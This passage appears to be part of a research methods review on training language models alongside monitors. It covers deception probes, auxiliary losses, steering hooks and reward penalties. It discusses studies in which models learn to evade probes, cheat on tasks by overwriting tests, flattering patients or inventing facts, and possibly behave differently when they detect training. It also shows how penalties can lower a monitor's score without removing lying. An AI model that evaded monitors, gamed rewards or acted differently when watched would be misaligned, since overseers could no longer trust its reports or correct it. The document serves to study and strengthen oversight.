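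But a conflict rate near 50% doesn't show that they are incompatible either. Unrelated gradients, like random vectors, are almost perpendicular, and their tiny cosine is about as likely to be negative as positive. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) treats a rate of 53.8% as confirming an intrinsic conflict, but that figure isn't enough evidence by itself. The team should compare the full distribution of cosines with the distribution for a sham loss trained on random labels.

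### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested a loss that resembles a monitor's. They gave image and text classifiers extra outputs and trained those outputs to predict activations inside the same network. The total loss was

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_c is the classification loss, a₁ to aₙ are the chosen activations, the â values are the network's predictions of them, and w_s sets the weight of self-prediction. The gradient also reached the activations being predicted, so training could reduce the prediction error by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

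The researchers suspected that training would do the second and make the networks simpler. They used two measures of simplicity. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, where a narrow spread means that more weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters the network effectively uses from how the loss behaves near the trained weights. Before measuring either, they removed the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure. They trained each variant ten times:

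| Task | Values of w_s | Spread of final weights | RLCT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | Narrower, usually more so as w_s rose | Lower, and falling as w_s rose | Almost unchanged, except in small networks |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5, 1, 2 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Lower, and falling as w_s rose | No improvement |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 100, 500 | Narrower, more so at 500 | Lower, and lowest at 500 | Slightly higher |

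The digit networks had one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units. At loss weights of 20 and 50, the networks with 64 or 128 units largely failed to learn the digits. Their RLCT values were meaningless because training had not reached a minimum around which to measure. The larger networks learned the digits at the same loss weights.

The experiments are good evidence that a self-prediction loss can change a network while barely changing its accuracy, but weaker evidence that self-prediction caused the change. Premakumar and colleagues compared their self-predicting networks only with networks that had no extra loss. An equally strong loss of another kind, such as one for predicting something irrelevant, might have simplified the networks just as much.

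Step size is another possible explanation. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, analysed networks trained by plain gradient descent on noisy labels. In a linear network whose main and auxiliary tasks are identical, an auxiliary weight of β multiplies the effective learning rate by 1 + β, while the second set of labels helps to average out the noise. The final error, relative to training without the auxiliary loss, is

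1 − β(1 − β)/(1 + β)

A weight of 0.41 cuts the error by 17%, a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a weight of 2 raises it by 67%, although the second task adds no new requirement. Premakumar and colleagues used gradient descent without Adam's rescaling for the digits and film reviews, with auxiliary weights as high as 500, so larger steps may have contributed to those results. They used Adam for the photographs, where the RLCT still fell but the spread of the network's weights showed no steady trend. The RLCT is also hard to estimate, and the researchers chose the settings for estimating it partly by judging the shape of the loss curves.

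Two extra arms would help settle the matter. In one, the network would predict the activations of a frozen, untrained network of the same size, with those activations scaled to match its own. That target is just as large and depends on the same images, but it doesn't describe the network being trained. In the other, the network would predict its own activations with a stop-gradient on the targets, which would remove the direct pressure to make them predictable. The team would match the size of the auxiliary gradient across all arms, as with any sham.

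A follow-up adds some evidence that self-prediction makes networks easier to read. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained image classifiers to predict their own attention, the scores that determine which parts of an image influence the result. A second network had to tell a classifier's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. When neither network had learned to predict its own attention, the second was right 52.8% of the time, close to chance. It reached 70.6% when only the network being read had learned self-prediction, and 80.9% when both had. The classifiers' accuracy on images did not change significantly.

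This is encouraging for a team that wants readable models, but the self-predicting networks also had extra components that switched some attention scores off. These made their attention patterns sparser, which may have made scrambling easier to spot. Farrell and colleagues checked whether these networks were better at learning any second task and found no significant advantage on new images, but that check doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra components.

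### Load-balancing losses in large models

Developers of large language models have long used auxiliary losses for a more practical purpose. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Left alone, the router may send almost everything to one or two experts. A load-balancing loss measures the traffic and pushes it towards an even split. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write it as

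L_balance = α Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is expert i's traffic relative to an even share, Pᵢ is its average routing score, and α is the weight. Suppose there are four experts, each token goes to one of them, and each token's scores sum to 1. With even routing, every f is 1 and every P is 0.25, so the sum is 1. If one expert has 70% of both the tokens and the scores and the others have 10% each, the sum is 2.8 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.08. The counts in f carry no gradient, so the loss acts through P and pushes hardest against the busiest expert's scores.

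Balancing the load across experts can also lower the language-modelling loss, because experts that receive no tokens learn nothing and only take up memory. But Wang and colleagues found that a large weight α on the balancing loss made the model worse at predicting text, while a small one left the experts badly unbalanced. They blame the worse predictions on "interference gradients" from the balancing loss that conflict with language modelling.

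Their alternative sends no balancing gradient to the model. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each batch, the program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount, such as 0.001, and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

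With this method, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in a 1-billion-parameter model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in a 3-billion-parameter one. The busiest expert's load fell from 72% above average to 4% above in the smaller model, and from 52% to 4% in the larger. Each perplexity improvement is equivalent to a 0.006 drop in loss, slightly less than the standard deviation between seeds in the 300-million-parameter models described earlier, although larger models may vary less. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of interference, because the bias method balanced the experts much better.

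Later comparisons of balancing methods disagree. In *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Han and Zhong (2026) trained 216 models to find good settings for four methods. In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba trained larger models that send each token to 3 of 768 experts. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) compared the methods on seven benchmarks.

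| Source | Total parameters | Measure | Auxiliary loss | Bias method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 billion | Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 billion | Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Han and Zhong | 1 billion | Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| Jin and colleagues | 18.9 billion | Language-modelling loss (lower is better) | 1.753 | 1.743 |
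| Teng and colleagues | 746 million | Average benchmark score (higher is better) | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Teng and colleagues | 10.3 billion | Average benchmark score (higher is better) | 66.3 | 64.3 |

Teng and colleagues suggest that small batches may have made the bias method perform worse in their smaller model. In their larger model, they tuned the method separately with a bigger batch, and it still came second. The strength of the auxiliary loss also varied widely between papers. Han and Zhong got their best result with an auxiliary loss at a weight of 1, a thousand times the weight in Wang and colleagues' main comparison.

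The results are probably mixed because the choice usually matters little, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Slicing and Dicing*. Across more than 2,000 training runs testing many design choices, they found that balancing settings had small effects within reasonable ranges. With up to 512 experts, the only combination that did clearly worse paired a strong auxiliary loss (α = 0.01) with a bias step of 0.001. However, these comparisons mostly concern prediction and benchmark scores, and a balancing loss could change what each expert learns without affecting either.

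Current models often combine the two methods. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, corrects the common belief that DeepSeek-V3 had no balancing loss. It relied mainly on biases but kept a very weak loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Its successor does the same, and recent reports from other projects describe similar recipes:

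| Report | Weight of balancing loss | Other auxiliary losses |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) | 0.0001 | Predicting several tokens ahead: 0.3, later 0.1 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | 0.0005 | Limiting the size of router outputs: 0.00001 |
| *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) | 0.001 | Limiting the size of router outputs: 0.0001 |

The bias method adds no gradient of its own, but it still decides which experts process each token, and so which weights learn from it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes early runs with unstable routers, after which the developers replaced the fixed bias steps with smoother ones. The Beam developers also saw instability late in training and stopped using a constant step size after warm-up. A team that replaces its probe's loss with an adjustment outside the gradient should test that adjustment as carefully as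 it would test the loss.

### Fine-tuning against a toxicity probe

Load balancing shows how an auxiliary loss can affect performance, but the team also needs to know whether its probe will still work after training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes to recognise toxic responses from the activations of Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, then used the probes in two kinds of fine-tuning.

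In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic online comments, with the probe's score as a penalty:

L = L_LM + λ · p_probe(h)

Here L_LM is the language-modelling loss, and p_probe is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the activations h. The probe stayed frozen, but the gradient passed through it into the model.

The other method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer one over the other. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe picked the least and most toxic as the training pair. No gradient passed through the probe. In a comparison run, a classifier that read only the text picked the pairs.

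After training, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes they had trained against, held-out probes they had kept out of training, and new probes fitted to the finished model. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probe | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
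| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22–23% of the time. Supervised training made it more toxic even with the penalty, and the training probe became slightly less accurate. DPO reduced toxicity, and probes stayed more accurate when a probe rather than the text classifier had chosen the preference pairs. Using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUC after DPO to 0.994 but made no clear difference in supervised training.

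Wehner and Fritz conclude that whether probes remain useful depends on the training method. They suggest that a gradient through the probe lets the model evade it directly, whereas DPO encourages the model to keep the features that separate good responses from bad ones. This explanation is plausible and fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that how a lie detector is used in training can determine whether the model becomes honest or learns to evade the detector. But the two methods also used different training text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

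The results are also noisy. Wehner and Fritz ran each version with one seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the penalty's apparent benefit in supervised training is a difference of three responses. In a separate sweep with ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 had no consistent effect on toxicity, which ranged from 32% to 42% across three ways of combining the probes.

High AUCs don't guarantee that a deployed probe will still work. AUC measures only whether toxic responses score higher than harmless ones. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered all the scores while mostly preserving their order. If a toxic response's score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the harmless ones fall too, the AUC may not change, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 will now miss the toxic response. The team should also report the detection rate at the original threshold. Toxicity is easy to see in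 the text, so these results may not carry over to deception, which can be hard to detect from the answer alone.

### Choosing and reporting the loss weight

A value such as λ = 0.1 means little by itself, because it depends on the units of the two losses. The team should also report the relative size of the gradients on the shared weights:

r = λ|g_a| / |g_t|

Suppose λ is 0.1, the auxiliary gradient has norm 5 and the task gradient has norm 2, so r is 0.1 × 5 / 2 = 0.25. If the task gradient later shrinks to 0.4 while the auxiliary gradient stays the same, r rises to 1.25, and the auxiliary loss has more influence than the task. The team should log r throughout training, and separately for different layers. It should also report any rule that changes the loss's effective strength. For example, *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas* caps the auxiliary gradient at the size of the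 main one, and once the cap applies, raising the weight doesn't make the auxiliary gradient any larger.

The team can choose λ by running a pilot with λ = 0 and several larger values spaced by factors of three or ten, going high enough to hurt task performance. If the effect on the model grows steadily with λ, as the RLCT results did, the loss is a more likely cause than chance. The team should then use the smallest value that produces the intended effect, judged by measures the auxiliary loss doesn't optimize. The probe's own loss is a poor guide, just as the draft-head results were a poor guide to He and colleagues' collapsed models.

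The best value may change with model size. Premakumar and colleagues' small networks failed at weights that larger ones tolerated, so a pilot on small models could make a loss look more harmful than it is at full size. A few short full-size runs, branched from a checkpoint, would at least show whether r and the conflict rate are similar.

For the main comparison, the team needs one arm with λ = 0 and another with a sham loss that has a matching r. If it uses plain gradient descent, it should add an unmonitored arm with a higher learning rate to check for the effect Milanesio and colleagues describe. It should report results for every λ it tried, including failed runs, because a single well-chosen value can make a loss look harmless even if a slightly larger one would ruin the model.

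## Judging steering hooks left on during training

A steering hook changes the model's activations, so the loss and its gradient change too. A stop-gradient can keep training from altering the steering vector, but training still updates the weights using a loss that the vector has shifted. While the hook is on, it works like an extra layer that training cannot modify, and the other layers adapt to it.

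### The simplest case

Suppose a model has a single output, b + s, where b comes from the weights and s is the steering. The target is t, and the loss is ½(b + s − t)². The gradient for b is b + s − t, so training drives b to t − s. With the hook on, the output is then t, as it would be in a model trained without steering. When the team removes the hook, the output becomes t − s.

Training usually stops before it closes the whole gap. If b starts at b₀ and training closes a fraction k of the gap, then

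b = b₀ + k(t − s − b₀)

A model trained for the same time without steering would reach b₀ + k(t − b₀). The steered model's output is therefore lower by ks with the hook off and higher by (1 − k)s with it on. With b₀ = 0, t = 10 and s = 4:

| Fraction learned | Trained without steering | Steered, hook on | Steered, hook off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

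Early in training, the hook's effect appears mainly in the test with the hook on. By the end it appears only in the test with the hook off, so a team that tested only with the hook on would see nothing unusual.

Steering can also change a model that had nothing left to learn. If b₀ is already 10, training with the hook on pulls b down to 6. Using the hook on only some batches reduces the effect in proportion, so if it is on for 5% of batches, b settles at t − 0.05s.

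Fine-tuning can easily produce this kind of offset. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* describes a version of Gemma 3 12B fine-tuned to seek or avoid risk. The new behaviour came mostly from what amounted to an added steering vector.

A real network may compensate for a steering hook on some inputs and not others. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to the original weights. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the simplest LoRA update adds a fixed direction in an amount that depends on the input. The weights could therefore cancel the steering on prompts like the training data and leave it in place elsewhere. Removing the hook would then change the model's behaviour on familiar prompts, while keeping it on would change behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

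### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using compensation on purpose. If the training data would give a model an unwanted trait, developers add a vector for that trait to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. In the example above, setting s to 10 makes the gradient zero at the start, so b stays at 0. With a weaker vector, the model still learns some of the trait, while a stronger one pushes b below zero.

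Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method independently. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. To build an "evil" vector, they had the model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, then subtracted the average activations:

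e = average activation (evil) − average activation (helpful)

During fine-tuning they replaced the activations h at one layer with h + αe, where α sets the strength. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with α = 5:

| Model and training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steered | Trained subject, no steering | Trained subject, steered |
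|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| 7B, legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| 7B, medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| 7B, security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| 32B, code | 4.2 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| 32B, legal | 40.8 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
| 32B, medical | 35.4 | 0.4 | 64.3 | 3.2 |
| 32B, security | 40.8 | 1.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

Steering cut misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 96.6% in the smaller model. It also stopped the larger model from learning most of the behavior in three of the four datasets. The vector therefore blocked more than the spread of misalignment, although this may seem like a benefit when the behavior is giving harmful advice. If the vector already supplies most of what a model needs to imitate bad medical advice, the weights need to change little during training.

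The results depended on the steering strength (α). For the 7B model trained on medical advice, α = 1 cut general misalignment by 87% with no loss of learning in the trained subject, whereas α = 5 cut that learning by 43%. With the code data, α = 1 raised the share of incoherent answers to general questions from 19% to 55%, but α = 5 lowered it to 3%. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent, so a model can look safer just by giving more incoherent answers. Each figure comes from one run, and some of the irregularity may be noise.

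Steering with the evil vector during fine-tuning also raised scores on a Faroese reading test, which has nothing to do with evil. The average score over five seeds was 40.7% without steering, rose with every increase in steering strength, and reached 48.9% at α = 5. The standard deviation between seeds was about one point or less, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting, but they did not compare it with a random vector, so the gain may not depend on the vector's meaning.

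Adding the evil vector during reinforcement learning stopped a 3-billion-parameter model from improving at school mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, averaged over three seeds. With the vector added, accuracy ended at 66.0% for α = 1 and 38.3% for α = 5. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model writes itself, so a vector that makes its answers worse could leave it with almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy still reached 91.0% with inoculation prompting, which uses a system prompt to ask for the bad behaviour during training.

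### When the model stops responding to the vector

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe preventative steering as one of several ways of "explaining away" a trait. They used it with DPO. In their version of the loss, the push from each pair of responses is proportional to

σ(−(βΔ_θ + λΔ_A))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Δ_θ measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than it did at the start, and Δ_A measures how much the steering vector favours it. The constants β and λ set their weights. At the start Δ_θ is zero, so without steering the push is σ(0) = 0.5. If λΔ_A is 2, the push is σ(−2) = 0.12, about a quarter as strong. The vector already accounts for part of the preference, so the weights have less to learn.

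To test steering during training, researchers rewrote 5% of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B to show a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or a habit of bringing up goblins. Steering the model towards the trait during training substantially reduced how often the finished model showed it.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to strengthen a model's refusals of harmful requests by steering on the preferred responses, and found that the refusal vector had less effect on the finished model. A vector recomputed from the finished model was also weaker than expected, though the loss was smaller. They suggest that "the model has an incentive to fight the intervention" when the data reward the opposite behaviour. Steering the rejected responses towards refusal worked better and left the vector more usable.

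The b + s example leaves this out, because its hook always moves the output by s. A team that uses steering for diagnosis might take a weak response to its deception vector as evidence that the model has become less deceptive, when training has only made the model less sensitive to that vector.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Instead of adding a vector, CAFT removes chosen directions from the residual stream during fine-tuning, as *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. For a direction d of length 1, the hook replaces the activations h with

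h′ = h − d(d · h)

The same operation removes the gradient's component along d during the backward pass. Earlier layers therefore get no signal through that point to write more or less of the concept, so the model has to fit the data in other ways.

Removing a direction during training can also make the rest of the model compensate for it. Suppose an output is p + q, where p comes through the removed direction and q through everything else. At the start, p is 3 and q is 5, and the target is 10. With p removed, training raises q to 10, so the output jumps to 13 when the hook comes off. If p had been near zero at the start, removing the hook would have changed almost nothing. CAFT is therefore easier to interpret when the model makes little use of the direction before fine-tuning.

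*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a small study, tested the idea on a model that had learned to produce the content its training examples warned against. Setting the related internal features to zero while the model generated text had no effect, and the model still produced the content 88% of the time. Fine-tuning with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a coding test. The extra training could itself explain part of the drop. Repeating the fine-tuning with random features held at zero would separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of zeroing the related features.

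*Unsupervised Identification* raises the separate problem that removing a concept also removes any information in it that the task needs. It proposes changing the gradients instead, so the model keeps the concept without learning a misleading association with it.

A network can also recover a behaviour without restoring the direction that a team removed. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* describes five models whose weights were edited to remove or weaken a refusal direction. The edit reduced their average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then raised the rate to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. Because the edit was in the weights and not applied by a hook, training could have restored the direction, but it reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. A team that looks for compensation only along its steering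 direction could therefore miss most of it.

### Can a model tell that something is changing its activations?

A model's weights can adapt to a hook even if the model can't detect it. But if the model can detect the hook, it could learn to behave differently depending on whether the hook is present.

In 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models can tell when their activations have been disturbed. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* reports the results for four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read two sentences. The researchers disturbed its activations on one of them, either with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, or by adding Gaussian noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. At suitable strengths, all four models were right about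 80% of the time or more, where chance is 50%, and the two Qwen models were always right.

The disturbance might have drawn the models towards the affected sentence, whatever the question. To check, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Models that always picked the disturbed sentence would have been right half the time. Across the strengths used in later tests, the models were right at least 95% of the time.

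Telling dropout and noise apart was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing so without examples, and it had a strong bias towards answering "dropout". From the weakest to the strongest setting, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% on dropout and from 4.3% to 15.5% on noise, so its average rose from about 50% to 57%. After nine labelled pairs of examples, its average accuracy passed 70%, while Llama and the Olmo model stayed only slightly above chance. Qwen3-32B also generally learned better from correct labels than from swapped ones, which suggests that it already associated each disturbance with its name to some extent.

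Developers have traditionally used dropout only in training, so Fornasiere and colleagues raise the possibility of "training awareness". A model that could recognise dropout might give the expected answers in training and different ones afterwards. They also note that developers can easily remove this signal, and many recent language models don't use dropout.

None of this shows that models can detect monitoring. A probe that only reads activations doesn't change them, so it creates no disturbance for the model to recognise. A steering hook does create one, but usually on every token, whereas these models could compare a disturbed sentence with an undisturbed one. The researchers also asked the models directly about the disturbance, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would notice it unprompted or act on it. Still, teams that train with a hook have reason to check whether the model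 behaves differently without it.

### What to check when steering is used for diagnosis

A team that only wants to know what a direction does can steer saved checkpoints without changing the training run. If the question requires steering during training, the team needs to run several tests on the finished model.

The team should start with the removal test, which compares results with the hook on and off. They should repeat the test with the vector at several strengths to see whether the model still responds to it normally, as Bhalla and colleagues did for refusals.

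The steering strength used in training also needs to vary. In the simple example, the hook-off output falls linearly, by k for each extra unit of steering. If the trait falls steadily as training strength rises, compensation is a plausible explanation. A sudden drop at one strength, especially with a loss of coherence or task accuracy, suggests that steering has disrupted training. Negative strengths are also useful, because compensation should then leave the model with more of the trait.

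Random-direction controls need careful matching, and changed wording is a poor sign that a direction matters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example from a model that was not being trained. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 answers out of 50 in two tests. The behaviour of interest still appeared in 19 and 23 answers, compared with 21 and 23 without the hook.

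A random direction can also be too weak a control. It is nearly perpendicular to any given concept's direction, so removing it barely affects most concepts, as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out. As in a sham run, the team should match random directions to the tested direction on more than length. If the hook adds a vector, the team could use random vectors that raise the training loss at the first step by the same amount, since training compensates for that increase.

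The number of random directions also limits how small the p-value can be. With ten, it can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the real direction has a larger effect than all of them. Getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 random directions, which is feasible on a saved checkpoint but rarely with full training runs.

The team also has to test behaviour that seems unrelated to the steered trait, because the Faroese result shows that effects can appear where nobody would think to look. Bhalla and colleagues also found that interventions meant to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, often reduced others, including emoji and tables. A broad set of ordinary tasks is therefore a better check than a few tests chosen because they seem related to the vector.

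Finally, the team should try prompts that evoke the trait. In the simple example, a prompt that itself shifts the activations by s brings the output back from t − s to t, so a trait that seems absent with the hook off could return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which suppressed behaviour returns more strongly when a prompt's activations are closer to those of the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that after several common remedies, misbehaviour still reappears with the right cues, though it did not test preventative steering. For a model trained with an evil vector, the natural test is to ask it to play a villain and then ask it ordinary questions.

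## Judging monitors that feed the reward or select the data

If the deception probe's score goes into the reward, or decides which examples the model trains on, it affects which answers training reinforces. A monitor can therefore change a model without adding a loss or changing its activations directly. The team wants this kind of monitor to change the model, so it has to check whether the model learned the intended behaviour and whether the probe still works afterwards.

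### How a score reaches the weights

Suppose the model writes N answers to a prompt x. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the program moves the weights in the direction

g = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives to answer yᵢ, Rᵢ is that answer's reward and R̄ is the group's average reward. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely, and the bracket is the answer's advantage. This is called a policy gradient. If the team subtracts λ times the probe's score mᵢ from each reward, the update becomes

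g_monitored = g − (λ/N) Σ (mᵢ − m̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The program treats mᵢ as a constant, so no gradient passes through the probe. But the new term still makes answers with above-average scores less likely and those with below-average scores more likely.

If the probe reads the live model, its score for a given text also depends on the weights. The policy gradient leaves out this dependence, so it has no term that pushes the activations directly towards a lower score. Using the score as a loss would add one. Wong and colleagues still found representation drift with penalties alone. One possible reason is that making low-scoring answers more likely also changes the activations that produce them, but their experiments don't establish this.

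Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for straying from the starting model π₀. Bhalla and colleagues use a standard formula for the model that such training would produce if it reached its optimum:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Subtracting λm from the reward multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−λm/β), then rescales the total to 1. Suppose that without the probe, the model would be honest half the time, and that the probe would catch half of its lies. With λ/β = 2 and a score of 1 for caught lies and 0 for everything else, the result is:

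| Kind of answer | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 64% |
| Lie the probe catches | 25% | 4% |
| Lie the probe misses | 25% | 32% |

The penalty cuts lying from 50% to 36% of answers, but the share of lies the probe catches also falls, from 50% to 12%. Training can therefore lower a monitor's score without removing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. The calculation assumes that the probe gives each text a fixed score, so this can happen without representation drift.

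### Why dropping flagged answers is also an intervention

Dropping flagged answers may seem more neutral than penalising them, but it changes the comparison for the answers that remain. Take the earlier group of four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, in which the monitor flags one of the correct ones:

| What happens to the flagged answer | Its advantage | The other correct answer | Each incorrect answer |
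|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| It loses its point | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| The program drops it | No update | 0.67 | −0.33 |

If the monitor flags both correct answers, dropping them leaves two answers with equal rewards, so the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt. Wong and colleagues point out that heavy screening therefore shrinks the effective batch.

Filtering has a stronger effect in supervised training, where the model learns to imitate the examples it sees. A model that fits the filtered data perfectly will never produce what the filter removed, as if the penalty for producing it were infinite. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat data filtering, reward changes and steering as ways of making the same kind of change to what a model learns.

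Anthropic says in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that it does not directly train against its reinforcement learning monitors, but that it uses the same tools to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. This filtering affects what the model learns to imitate, even though it doesn't reward the model for a low score.

### Real monitors and monitors with random errors

Wong and colleagues ran the most thorough controlled comparison of reward monitors so far. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks that it could cheat on:

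| Task | Reward | How the model could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests |
| Patients' medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Telling patients what they want to hear |
| Short biographies | Points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double | Inventing facts |

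The study used ten seeds per condition and 670 runs in total, each taking 8 to 12 GPU-hours. The controls included the model before training, a model trained with the loophole closed, and one trained with the loophole open and no monitor.

On the programming task, they also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels to reach 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy. The 50% version is a sham monitor, because its penalties carry no information about cheating. The other two isolate the effect of how many errors a monitor makes from the effect of their pattern, since the model can't learn to exploit random errors.

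The real monitors were a probe trained on other examples of deception and a much larger language model that judged each answer. On recorded examples, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. Most training runs with penalties from either monitor still ended in cheating. The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating and preserved performance at least as well. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work during training.

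The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern of errors. Flipping 30% of labels at random gives a monitor that catches 70% of cheating and flags 30% of honest answers. The real probe caught 51% of cheating, and the judge 67%, with far fewer false alarms. Some of the artificial monitors' advantage may have come from catching more cheating. A fairer control would match the real monitor's detection and false alarm rates separately, then place the errors at random.

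The rewards explain some of the results. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, and a 90% accurate monitor with a penalty of 3 takes away 2.7 on average, leaving 0.8. Honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time earn 1.55 on average, or 1.25 after subtracting 0.3 for false alarms. On the same assumptions, a 70% accurate monitor leaves 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty. Cheating and honesty earn the same when the monitor is about 83% accurate. A team can do this calculation before training to check that honest attempts will earn more than cheating, but it doesn't predict how the monitor's accuracy will change during the run.

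The judge's accuracy on cheating answers fell by 43% over the first three seeds. The accuracy of three other judges that played no part in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. A team therefore can't assume that a second monitor will stay reliable just because it is kept out of training, especially if it is the same kind of monitor as the first.

### Repeated seeds and new seeds

Wong and colleagues also trained a more specific probe on answers from models that had learned to cheat in three unmonitored runs. They then used it to set penalties in ten new runs, three with the same seeds as the unmonitored runs and seven with different seeds.

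| Runs | Average representation drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specific probe, same three seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Specific probe, seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| General deception probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |

The probe suppressed cheating in both groups. If the team had tested it only on the seeds that supplied its data, they would have found no drift and might have declared it safe.

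It is unclear why the seeds mattered so much. Once the first penalty changes an update, a run with an old seed no longer repeats the earlier run, though it still gets the same problems in the same order. Three runs are also a small sample. Whatever the reason, a monitor should be judged on different seeds from the ones used to build it.

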